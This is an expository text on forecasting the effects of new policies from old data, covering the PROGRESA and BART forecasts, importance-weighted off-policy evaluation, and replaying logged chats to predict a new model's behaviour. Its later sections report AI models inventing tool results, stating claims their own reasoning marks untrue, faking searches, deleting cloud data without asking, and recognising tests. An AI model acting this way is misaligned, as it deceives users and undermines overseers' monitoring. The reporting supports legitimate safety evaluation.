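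School was already free in those villages, so the data contained no variation in its price. Wages did vary, and a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned. In Todd and Wolpin's model, a family chooses between school ($s = 1$) and work ($s = 0$) for one child, and cares about schooling and about its consumption $c$. If the family has income $y$ apart from the child's earnings, the child could earn $w$, and the government pays $t$ for attendance, the budget is

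$$c = y + w(1-s) + ts = (y+t) + (w-t)(1-s)$$

The right-hand form is the budget of a family that gets no subsidy, has an income of $y+t$ and has a child who could earn $w-t$. The median family in the data had a monthly income of 660 pesos (about $66). Todd and Wolpin used the median wage for a day labourer, 550 pesos, as the child's possible earnings. The programme paid 200 pesos a month for a boy in the first year of secondary school.

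| Family | Consumption if the child is at school | Consumption if the child works |
|---|---|---|
| Income 660, wage 550, no subsidy | 660 | 1,210 |
| Income 660, wage 550, subsidy 200 | 860 | 1,210 |
| Income 860, wage 350, no subsidy | 860 | 1,210 |

The families in the last two rows face the same choice, so they will decide the same way if they also have the same tastes. Families like the one in the last row already existed in the control villages.

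To make the prediction, Todd and Wolpin took each child in the control group, added the child's subsidy to the family's income and subtracted it from the wage. They then estimated the enrolment rate among children with roughly those values, using an average that gave the closest matches the most weight. The predicted effect is the average difference between that enrolment rate and the child's own enrolment. The method requires no formula for how much families value schooling or money. Todd and Wolpin cite Marschak and Hurwicz for the principle that an analyst can estimate the effect of a new policy without specifying the complete structure.

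The same method works for other programmes. If the government tops up wages by 10%, a worker on 50 pesos an hour should work the hours that an otherwise similar worker on 55 pesos works now. If it gives people money instead, each should work the hours that an otherwise similar person with the same wage and more income works now.

### Where the match breaks down

The match fails if the child can also stay at home, neither working nor studying. In that case the subsidised family has only its income of 660 pesos to spend, because it gets neither the wage nor the subsidy, while the matched family has 860. Staying at home is therefore more attractive for the matched family, while school and work are worth the same to both, so the prediction understates how many children the subsidy will bring to school. Todd and Wolpin note that an analyst can still forecast in this case, but only by assuming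 a particular formula for the family's preferences.

The prediction can also fail if families care about more than the subsidy's monetary value. The equation treats a peso from the government like any other peso. If parents take the grant as a sign that the authorities value education, they may send a child to school for that reason, and data on unsubsidised families would not show this effect. Todd and Wolpin analysed a wage subsidy and found that a good feeling about the subsidy does not bias the prediction if it adds the same amount to well-being whatever people choose. By the same reasoning, a good feeling that families get only when the child attends would raise enrolment above the prediction.

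Some subsidy designs also rule out a match. If the second-year payment is larger for children who also attended in the first year, no combination of incomes and wages reproduces the incentive. Even without such a bonus, an analyst whose model covers several years must match the child's wage in each year. If families cannot borrow, the analyst must also match their income in each year instead of in total, which requires more data.

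Finally, the prediction again relies on the complete record assumption, which here means that families with the same income must have the same mix of tastes, whatever child wage they face. If parents care less about school in villages with high child wages, part of the apparent effect of wages is really an effect of taste, and the prediction will overstate what a subsidy can do.

### The prediction against the experiment

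Todd and Wolpin predicted effects for about 800 children aged 12 to 15. The table shows the rise in enrolment in percentage points.

| Group | Predicted | Measured in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Boys 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Boys 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Girls 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| Girls 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |

Todd and Wolpin conclude that the predictions usually come within 30% of the measured effect, but this is true of only three of the six rows. The predictions correctly put the effect on girls well above the effect on boys, which is useful for a government deciding where to spend money. For boys, though, the model put the whole effect in the wrong age group, and the overall figure looks good because the two errors nearly cancel.

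The benchmark is also uncertain. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010) measured an effect of 6.6 points (standard error 2.7) for boys aged 12 to 15 in the same experiment. Todd and Wolpin's figure of 2.8 comes from a smaller sample that excludes families with a self-employed parent. The 0.7-point gap between prediction and measurement means little because the measurement could easily be off by several points.

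Todd and Wolpin also predicted the effects of subsidies that the government never tried, but only for children who had matches in the data. For a child who could earn 550 pesos, a subsidy of 200 requires a match with a wage of 350, and the lowest wage in any village was 330. Raising the subsidy by half, to 300 pesos, requires a match with a wage of 250, which nobody in the data faced. Across the sample, an increase of this proportion raised the share of boys with no usable match from about 11% to 64%, and the share of girls from 10% to 38%. Todd and Wolpin reported an effect of 3.1 points for boys under the larger subsidy, but it describes only the minority of boys who still had matches. The overlap condition therefore applies here in a new form, since the old data don't have to contain the new policy but must contain people whose circumstances match those the policy would create.

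### A grant and a wage cut

Attanasio and colleagues instead fitted a model of schooling decisions to boys aged 10 to 16 in both groups of villages in the experiment, to estimate the effect of the grant separately from that of the wage. In the model, boys (or their parents) take into account that attending this year makes it possible to finish later grades, some of which bring larger grants. They estimated that a peso of grant had about four times as much effect as a peso taken off the wage, and a statistical test firmly rejected equal effects. In simulations, cutting wages by 44%, roughly the size of the average grant, raised the probability of attending by only 2.1%.

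Attanasio and colleagues present this as evidence against a fuller family model that Todd and Wolpin had estimated, which they say treats a grant and a wage cut as equivalent. It is less clearly evidence against the rewritten budget. If a family values each peso only a quarter as much when the child works as when the child studies, then for the median family a 200-peso grant raises the value of school relative to work by 200, and a 200-peso wage cut raises it by 50. This reproduces the ratio of four. But the match in the working paper also adds 200 pesos to the family's income, which is worth 200 if the child studies and 50 if the child works. The wage cut and the extra income together raise the relative value of school by 50 + 150 = 200, the same as the grant.

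Attanasio and colleagues suggest another reason why the match might fail. The programme pays the mother, whereas a child's wage may go to the child or to either parent. If mothers spend money differently, or gain influence in the family when they control more of it, two families with the same total budget can make different choices. We can't tell from the ratio of four which explanation is right, and a developer faces the same difficulty whenever two incentives that seem equal reach people in different ways.

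To see what the experiment added, Attanasio and colleagues also fitted a model to the control villages alone, using responses to wages to predict the effect of the grant. The measured effect for boys aged 10 to 16 was 5.0 points. The control-only model predicted 3.1, while the model fitted to all villages gave 4.7. Only the 3.1 is a prediction of how people respond to an untried policy, because the data for the other model included families' responses to the grant. Even with those data, the model fitted to all villages missed the peak effect of 14 points at age 14.

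The grants also changed the wages that the predictions relied on. With more children in school, fewer were available for work, and Attanasio and colleagues estimate that child wages rose by 6% in the programme villages. This violates the assumption of no spillovers, because one family's decision affected what another family's child could earn. Higher wages pull children out of school, so accounting for them lowered the control-only prediction, which was already too low.

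Despite these problems, a model of decisions can help answer questions that the experiment alone cannot. Almost all younger children attended school anyway, so Attanasio and colleagues simulated moving the primary school grants to the secondary grades at the same total cost. The predicted effect on enrolment almost doubled. This prediction is more credible because the model was fitted to people's responses to actual grants, but the experiment did not test it.

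### Forecasting a railway

The best-known success of structural prediction is a forecast of ridership on BART, the rail system that opened around San Francisco in the early 1970s. Daniel McFadden and his team surveyed commuters before service began, fitted a model of how they chose to travel, and went back in 1975 to see what people did. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) reports that the model predicted BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, and the actual share was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%.

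A frozen prediction would have been impossible, since no log contains choices of a train that doesn't exist. McFadden's model instead describes every way of travelling by its attributes, such as cost, minutes of walking and minutes of waiting. Each attribute has a weight, and the weighted sum $V_i$ measures the appeal of option $i$. The probability that a commuter chooses it is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

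The weights on travel times and costs are the structural parameters. Train's (1977) *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* gives the estimates from 771 workers surveyed before BART was available. A minute of walking deterred people about 2.7 times as much as a minute on a bus. To add BART, the analyst calculates its times and costs, applies the old weights and includes it in the sum.

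Train's paper also shows that the famous figure depends on a choice made after the results were known. In the full comparison, commuters could get to BART by walking, driving or taking a bus. The model predicted that 7.5% of commuters would walk to BART, but only 0.6% did. Train then repeated the comparison without the option of walking to BART and without the four people who had chosen it. McFadden's published figures match this second comparison for every mode.

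| Share of work trips | Predicted, all options | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

With all options included, the model predicted almost twice as many BART trips as people made, and its forecast of 12.3% was closer to the official forecast than to the actual figure. Even in the favourable comparison, it underestimated driving alone by about 4 percentage points and overestimated bus travel by nearly 3. McFadden wrote that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how much they would use the bus.

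One possible cause of the errors was that the formula keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options the same when a third is added. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, although drivers have no reason to switch because of a bus's colour. BART resembled the bus, so the model might have overestimated how many drivers would switch. Train tried two models without this property. They overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original, so the formula was at most a small part of the problem.

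The weights held up fairly well. Train fitted new models to data collected after BART opened and found no significant difference between bus and BART in how people valued travel time, waiting or walking. The error came from what the model did not measure. Train had assumed that, apart from times and costs, walking to BART would appeal to people as much as walking to a bus, but the later data showed that it appealed to them significantly less. Records of people's choices before the opening could not have revealed this. Hypothetical questions might have helped, since McFadden later wrote that asking people what they would choose in well-structured imaginary situations makes forecasts for new products much better. Some of the data were also wrong, because the walking times to bus stops after the opening came from a plan for 1980 that included many bus lines not yet built.

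An AI developer takes the same risk by describing a new assistant in terms of attributes that earlier ones also had, such as speed, reply length and approval rate. Users may weigh those attributes as before but also respond to something no earlier assistant had.

### How few tests there are

PROGRESA and BART get so much attention partly because researchers have seldom checked structural predictions against later outcomes. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, trace the use of experiments to test such predictions to David Wise. In 1985 he fitted a model of housing demand to the control group of a rent subsidy experiment and compared the model's forecast with the measured effect. As far as they know, nobody else used this method until their own work on PROGRESA two decades later. In 1992 Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and Wise made a similar comparison without an experiment,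 fitting several models of retirement to data from before a firm offered older workers a bonus to leave.

Economists had an earlier chance to compare their models with experimental results in the 1970s, when the United States ran several experiments with a negative income tax, which pays people whose earnings fall below a set level. According to Todd and Wolpin, models fitted to non-experimental data implied that working hours respond somewhat more strongly to tax rates than the experiments showed. But the experiments had design problems, and economists did not presume that the experimental estimates were more accurate.

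Todd and Wolpin argue that such tests matter because researchers try many versions of a model before they settle on one, so a good fit to the data they used proves little. Structural models also contain assumptions that don't come from theory, such as the shape of a utility function or the distribution of random errors, and researchers choose these partly to make computation easier. When random assignment makes the two groups alike, a bad forecast for the group left out points to a fault in the model. The BART episode shows that researchers can also adjust the comparison after seeing the outcome.

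### Economic models and flexible learners

Most developers would train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on as much data as they have, rather than write down a theory of users' decisions. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on a simple task, predicting how people value gambles. For example, someone might consider a 50% chance of $100 worth the same as a certain $40. The data covered 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers.

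The economic models were expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, in which people can treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities. The flexible models were kernel regression, which averages over similar cases, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested on the same group of people, the flexible models did slightly better in most groups. They then trained on one group, tested on another, and divided the error by the smallest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group. In the middle 90% of cases, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both methods could transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest sometimes did much worse than prospect theory ever did in this range.

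The flexible models did worse mainly when the gambles changed. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups that had seen the same gambles, the difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the main problem was not that the forest had learned quirks of the people it was trained on. A forest trained on prizes of up to $100 can only average the answers it has seen, so it will value a gamble for $1,000 much like one for $100. Prospect theory describes a curve that continues beyond the data and may be roughly right there.

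For predictions about AI users, this suggests that theory helps most when the new policy puts people in unfamiliar situations, and hardly at all when they respond differently to a familiar one. In the plan example, a structural model helps by treating the changed response to a familiar situation as a response to an unfamiliar one. A model whose only input is "approval" can't predict the change, because that input is the same under both assistants. If the input is instead the chance that an approved plan is good, the new assistant changes it to 56%, and the model can predict what people do at that value. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the data on $F(0.56)$ and on the assumption that users know the chance is 56%.

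The comparison involved new groups of people, not new policies. Andrews and colleagues require the groups to come from a common pool, and they write that data from before and after a change such as BART are unlikely to do so. Their method would apply to such changes if researchers had many comparable pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but the scattered tests in housing, pensions, schooling and transport do not provide them.

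## Off-policy evaluation from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data recorded under another. Unlike a structural model, it doesn't need a theory of why people respond as they do. In importance weighting, its best-known form, the analyst reweights the old log so that the mix of recommendations or replies matches what the new policy would have produced. The technique suits web search, advertising and recommendation, where logs are enormous and companies can't try every idea on live users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that "off-policy" means only that the two policies differ. Estimating one policy's performance from the other's data requires further assumptions.

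### Reweighting the log

Suppose the response $y$ is a number, such as 1 if a user acts on a plan and 0 otherwise. Let $r_{\text{new}}(x,a)$ be the average response of users in context $x$ when the new policy shows them $a$. The analyst wants

$$V_{\text{new}} = \sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)\; r_{\text{new}}(x,a)$$

Nobody has observed $r_{\text{new}}$, but exogeneity lets the analyst replace it with $r_{\text{old}}(x,a)$, the average response if the old system had shown $a$ to everybody in context $x$. This works because exogeneity assumes that users in a given context respond to $a$ in the same way whichever rule picked it.

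The old system showed $a$ to only some of the people in context $x$, though. If nothing outside the log affected both the system's choice of people and their responses, those people respond like everyone else in that context, and the analyst can take $r_{\text{old}}(x,a)$ from their records. This step relies on the complete record assumption.

The analyst then multiplies and divides by the old policy's probability:

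$$V_{\text{new}} = \sum_x p(x) \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\; \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\; r_{\text{old}}(x,a)$$

Dividing by $\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)$ requires overlap, because the probability must be above zero for everything the new policy might show. The right-hand side is now an average over the old log in which a ratio multiplies each response. With $n$ records, the estimate is

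$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

The ratio $w_i$ is the importance weight. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain pick, records of that pick count double. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) start from this estimator in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. They write users' feedback as a single function of the context and the system's output and use it for both policies, so exogeneity is built into their notation.

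### Overlap without exogeneity

In the plan example, the old assistant approves 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and the new one approves all good plans and 80% of bad ones. Half of all plans are good. The log contains four kinds of event.

| Logged event | Share of log | Weight | Share who act | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a good plan | 45% | 1.0 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 100% | 0.50 |
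| Approval of a bad plan | 15% | 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Objection to a good plan | 5% | 0 / 0.1 = 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Objection to a bad plan | 35% | 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 | 0% | 0 |

The estimate matches the frozen prediction that 90% of users will act. With a million records, its margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. Overlap holds because the old assistant took each action available to the new one at least some of the time. But if users know how freely the new assistant approves plans, and act only when a plan has at least a 60% chance of being good, none of them will act. The estimate would then be wrong by 90 percentage points, and a larger log would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

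A common check on such estimates is whether the weights average 1 across the log, and here they do (0.50 + 0.40 + 0 + 0.10 = 1). But the check uses only what the two assistants do in each context, so it would give the same result however users responded.

Randomizing the old system's choices is the standard way to secure overlap and a complete record, but in this example it makes the violation of exogeneity worse. Suppose the old assistant had tossed a coin for each verdict, and users knew. An approval would leave the chance of a good plan at 50%, so users with a 60% threshold would never act. Every response in the log would be 0, and so would the estimate for any new assistant. The method would predict that nobody acts under the selective assistant from the original example, although 60% of users do.

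### Adding a model of the response

The direct method uses a user model in place of weights. The analyst fits a function $\hat r(x,a)$ to the logged responses, then averages it over what the new policy would show. The estimate may be unreliable if the new policy favours items the old one seldom showed. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, imagine a log in which one advertisement appears a million times and another a hundred times. A model that has to trade off errors on the two will fit the common one well and the rare one badly, so its estimate may be far off for a new policy that shows everybody the rare one.

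A doubly robust estimator starts from the direct estimate and uses the weighted log to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) \;+\; w_i\big(y_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The last term is the model's error on record $i$, multiplied by the importance weight. Suppose the model puts the chance of acting on an approved bad plan at 70%, when people in the log always did. The direct estimate is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 78%. Approvals of bad plans make up 15% of the log and have a weight of 2.67 and an error of 0.3, so the correction adds 12 points and brings the estimate back to 90%.

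Now suppose the model is right, but the developer believes the old assistant approved 50% of bad plans instead of 30%. The weight on those approvals falls to 1.6, and weighting alone gives 74%. The doubly robust estimate stays at 90%, because the wrong weights multiply only the model's errors, which are zero when the model is correct.

| | Direct | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and weights both right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
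| Model wrong | 78% | 90% | 90% |
| Weights wrong | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 78% | 74% | 85% |

These estimators are called doubly robust because the estimate still holds if either part is wrong. According to Swaminathan and Joachims, they also need less data than plain weighting when the model of the feedback is good.

Nothing in the table corrects for a change in how users respond. With correct weights and a large log, the model's prediction $\hat r$ cancels out of the formula and leaves $r_{\text{old}}$, the responses of people who were using the old assistant. The correction term compares the model's predictions with those same responses. If informed users stop acting on approvals, the predictions still match the old log, so there is no error to correct and the doubly robust estimate is still 90%.

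### What the record leaves out

Suppose the developer eventually learns which plans turned out badly, but the log omits the information the assistant used to judge each plan. The developer can then calculate only that approvals rise from 60% to 90% of plans, so every approval gets a weight of 1.5. The predicted share of users who act is still 90%, but the predicted share who act on a bad plan is 0.15 × 1.5 = 22.5%, when a complete record would give 40%. The estimate is too low because the missing information affected both the assistant's verdict and the outcome.

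Analysts can measure such errors directly in advertising, because platforms run randomised experiments on campaigns that can also be evaluated from logs. *Close Enough?* (2023), by Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer, compares experimental and log-based estimates for 663 experiments at Facebook. Facebook tends to show an advertisement to people who are likely to respond, many of whom would have bought the product anyway. The researchers tried to correct for this using more than 5,000 recorded features of each user and double machine learning, a method closely related to the doubly robust estimator above. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median estimated increase was 5% in the experiments and 24% without their random assignment. For early outcomes, such as viewing a page, the figures were 29% and 83%.

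Each of these comparisons involved the same users, platform and advertisement, so adaptation to a new policy can't explain the gap. The gap suggests that even 5,000 features did not capture some causes of exposure and purchase. A log of chatbot conversations could easily have the same fault if it omits the assistant's stored memories or the user's files.

Estimates are much better when the old system chose at random. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2011), Lihong Li, Wei Chu and colleagues used records from Yahoo's front page in which the site had picked news articles at random. Their offline estimates for several algorithms proved accurate when compared with live tests. Exogeneity is also plausible there, since a reader deciding whether to click on a headline has little reason to think about the rule that selected it.

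Some logs don't record the old policy's probability of making each choice. Strehl and colleagues estimate these probabilities from how often the system made each choice in each context. They show this can work even if the system never chose at random. If it always showed one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, to equal numbers of people, the analyst can treat the two days as a single policy that picked each advertisement half the time. This works only if Monday's users are interchangeable with Tuesday's. A developer could pool logs from two versions of an assistant in the same way. But if users had begun to distrust approvals by the time of the second version, the pooled log would mix two different responses to the same words.

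### Replies the old system never gave

When the old policy never showed an item, the item's importance weight has a zero in the denominator. Swaminathan and Joachims note that it is then easy to construct cases where learning from the log gives a bad policy, however large the log becomes. Writing about recommender systems, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) call this "the core issue" in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*. Off-policy evaluation can adjust for how often the old system showed each item, but it cannot correctly evaluate a good recommendation that a user never saw. They consider collecting data from users or experts specifically for this purpose promising, but expect it to be hard on a large scale.

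Rare choices cause a milder version of the problem, because a few records get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. A common remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 2 in the plan example, approvals of bad plans count 2 times instead of 2.67, and the estimated share of users who act falls from 90% to 80%. Strehl and colleagues prove that if the old policy's probabilities are known exactly and the outcome is never negative, the expected value of a capped estimate can be far below the true value but never above it.

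An underestimate is safe for a company forecasting its revenue but unsafe for a developer forecasting harm, since the cap also lowers the predicted share of users who act on a bad plan, from 40% to 30%. In the extreme case, none of a new assistant's replies appear in the log, so every record gets a weight of zero and the predicted harm is zero. Swaminathan and Joachims describe the same failure in training, where a policy can achieve a perfect score by avoiding everything in the data. They address it by rescaling the outcome so that anything missing from the log counts as the worst possible result.

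For language models, overlap can hold in theory and still be a problem in practice. A model that writes by sampling gives some probability to almost any text, so the old model could have written nearly any reply the new one writes. But a reply's importance weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words). As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted records are worth about $n$ divided by the average squared weight. If two models are so similar that this average is only 1.05 for a single token, it is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, for a reply of 200 tokens. A million logged replies then carry about as much information as 58 unweighted ones.

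The plan example avoids this by sorting replies into approvals and objections and computing weights for those two categories. This also requires assuming that users respond to the verdict and not to its wording. If the new assistant approves more warmly or gives better reasons, records of the old assistant's approvals may be poor evidence of how users will respond, even users who don't know the assistant has changed.

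### Error over a long conversation

In a conversation, the next response can depend on everything that came before, so the analyst has to weight the whole history. The weight is the product of the weights at each step:

$$W_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid x_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid x_t)}$$

Suppose each user brings several plans to the assistant, one after another. The average squared weight for one plan is 1.65, and if the plans are independent, each further plan multiplies it by 1.65.

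| Plans per user | Average squared weight | What a million logged users are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 606,000 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 82,000 |
| 10 | 150 | 6,700 |
| 20 | 22,600 | 44 |

The new assistant never objects to a good plan, so a single such objection in the old logs gives a user's entire history a weight of zero, which removes that user from the calculation. After ten plans, this has happened to 40% of users.

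The growth is exponential, and better statistics can't remove it in general. Nan Jiang and Lihong Li proved in 2016 that when each history counts as a separate state, the variance of any unbiased estimator has a lower limit that contains these squared products. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018), Qiang Liu and colleagues avoided this limit for systems where many histories lead to the same state. They weight each state by how often the two policies reach it, so the length of the path no longer matters. This suits a warehouse, where the current stock may be all that matters, better than a chat, where the state is the conversation so far and two long conversations are almost never the same.

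Errors also accumulate in a user model, although it has no weights to multiply. Suppose that at each turn the model's next message differs from a real user's with probability 2%. After ten turns, up to 18% of simulated conversations have diverged from the real ones. If the analyst is counting the turns on which a user follows bad advice, the error can reach about 1.0 turns in a ten-turn conversation and 3.7 in a twenty-turn one. As long as most conversations have not diverged, this worst-case error grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. The actual error may be smaller, because a simulated conversation that diverges can still end in the same decision.

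Adding history to the context makes exogeneity more believable for some users, but it reduces the overlap needed to estimate anything. A user who can learn about the assistant only from its verdicts will react to a run of approvals in the same way whichever assistant gave them, if the user starts with the same suspicions. Exogeneity can therefore hold for that user once the context includes the whole run, even though it fails for a single approval. Exogeneity still fails for a user who reads about the change in the news, because the conversation record doesn't include what they read. The old log contains some evidence about long runs of approvals, since the old assistant approves at least nine plans out of ten for about 5% of users. However, the earlier calculation suggested that a user needs about 21 plans to notice the change, and at that length a million logged users have an effective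 sample size of 27.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

In the replays by Williams and colleagues, the new model writes only the next reply in a logged conversation. This avoids the overlap problem for that reply, because the developer can grade what the new model writes even if the old model never wrote anything similar.

The rest of the conversation still comes from the old log, in which the old model wrote the assistant's earlier replies and the user responded to them. To make these openings representative of conversations with the new model, the analyst would have to weight each one by the product of the weights of its earlier replies, as in the formula above. Replay in effect sets those weights to 1.

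The plan example shows how this can mislead. Suppose half of the users who hear an objection to a bad plan argue back, and the new assistant gives way in 60% of those arguments. The old assistant objected to a bad plan in 35% of conversations, so a replay of its log predicts that the new one will give way in 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 10.5% of conversations. After release, the new assistant objects to a bad plan in only 10% of conversations, so it gives way in 3%. The prediction is 3.5 times the actual rate, even though half of the users who hear an objection still argue back. The replay would underestimate a failure that develops only after several flattering replies, because the old log contains few conversations of that kind.

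Williams and colleagues replayed conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would produce each of 20 kinds of undesired reply. The table gives the rates for five of these kinds, per 100,000 replies.

| Undesired reply | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
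| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating "facts" that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive because the rate had tripled. Overall, though, the replay was not clearly better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful where rates changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across several releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 84% of the time.

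Of the categories in the table, emotional reliance is where we would most expect a user's reactions over many turns to matter. The replay predicted a slight fall, but the rate rose by a factor of 2.5. The frozen user messages cannot explain the whole error, because the shift in people's conversations accounts for an error of at most about 2.5-fold and this forecast was wrong by a factor of three. Technical differences between the replay and the live product must explain part of it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns instead of one and found no meaningful improvement.

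OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, but the paper reports two sets. The team filed the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the replay and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts were blind to the results, but they don't show how accurate the method was at release.

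In a second test, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent logs. So the forecasts were still roughly informative despite a large mismatch in which model wrote the earlier replies and what people were asking about. This is encouraging for predicting what a model will write, though not for predicting how users will respond.

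A failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a million replays, so Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. This is importance weighting again, applied to contexts instead of replies. It works better here than in most logs because the developer chooses the sampling probabilities and so knows them exactly.

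### Replays before release in 2026

OpenAI has since used replays in its published safety reports. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 conversations with the new model and estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment policy, before any other safeguards (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI tested the method by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users and the model are the same in this test, so any difference must come from the replay itself or from chance. The results sometimes differed significantly from what GPT-5.4 had actually done, and OpenAI warned of biases in its estimates.

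Coding agents are harder to replay because they run programs, edit files and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict, so another language model simulates the results. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was more realistic when the simulator had the original files, the record of the original run and other reference material. A judge shown a real and a simulated version and asked to pick the real one chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A judge that could not tell them apart would choose it 50% of the time.

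OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each wrote the final turn of every task, with the earlier conversation held fixed. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Because both models faced identical histories, the comparison isolates a difference between the models on those tasks. Serious misbehaviour may not halve once employees work with Astra, since they may give it harder tasks or supervise it less closely.

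Models may also behave differently because they recognise the replay. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That makes it less likely that the result came from Astra behaving well for the test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

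Evaluating a new model beyond its next reply requires a person or a simulator to answer it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) keeps a real user's first message and uses a language model to write the later ones. The simulated conversation diverges from the logged one, and may end after a different number of turns, because the new assistant gives different replies. The user and assistant can now respond to each other, but the simulated user's habits still come from old conversations.

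Some developers finish their evaluation with a live comparison. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, tests every new candidate on the same simulated cases and checks the resulting conversations for failures. It then compares the candidate with the current agent online, where customers can respond to what the candidate actually says.

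## Users who respond to the algorithm itself

Customers in a live test can respond to what a new agent says, and may also respond to what they think it will do with their responses. For example, a listener may skip a song because they dislike it, or because they like it but want fewer songs of that kind. The log records the same skip in both cases, but if the service stops learning from skips, only the listener who likes the song has a reason to start playing such songs to the end.

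### What exogeneity requires

The frozen prediction relies on exogeneity, which means that in a given context, people respond to the same action in the same way under the old and new policies. Their overall behaviour may still differ greatly, because they see different things under each policy.

To see how it can fail, suppose a user chooses the response $y$ with the highest value of

$$u_\pi(x,a,y) + W_\pi(x,a,y)$$

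Here $u$ is what the user expects to gain from the response itself, and $W$ is what the user expects to gain from the way the system reacts to it. Both depend on what the user believes about the policy. In the plan example, exogeneity failed through $u$, because acting on an approval is worth less when the assistant approves nearly everything. It can also fail through $W$, in three ways:

- *Shaping future output.* The user treats a response as an instruction, like the Facebook user who skips an interesting post to keep similar ones out of the feed.
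- *Gaming a decision.* The system judges the user, for instance as a credit risk, and the user changes the behaviour that the judgement relies on.
- *Learning to use a better tool.* The user finds that a new system can follow more detailed requests, and starts to make them.

These cases differ in whether the developer and the users want the same thing. A music service and its listeners both want the service to find songs the listeners enjoy. A lender wants to know who will repay, while applicants want the loan whether or not they will repay it.

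Planning ahead doesn't violate exogeneity by itself. If the same responses best serve their goals under both policies, users who plan ahead will respond the same way to both. Their logged behaviour is then a misleading guide to what they like, but it still correctly predicts what they will do.

### A game between a user and a service

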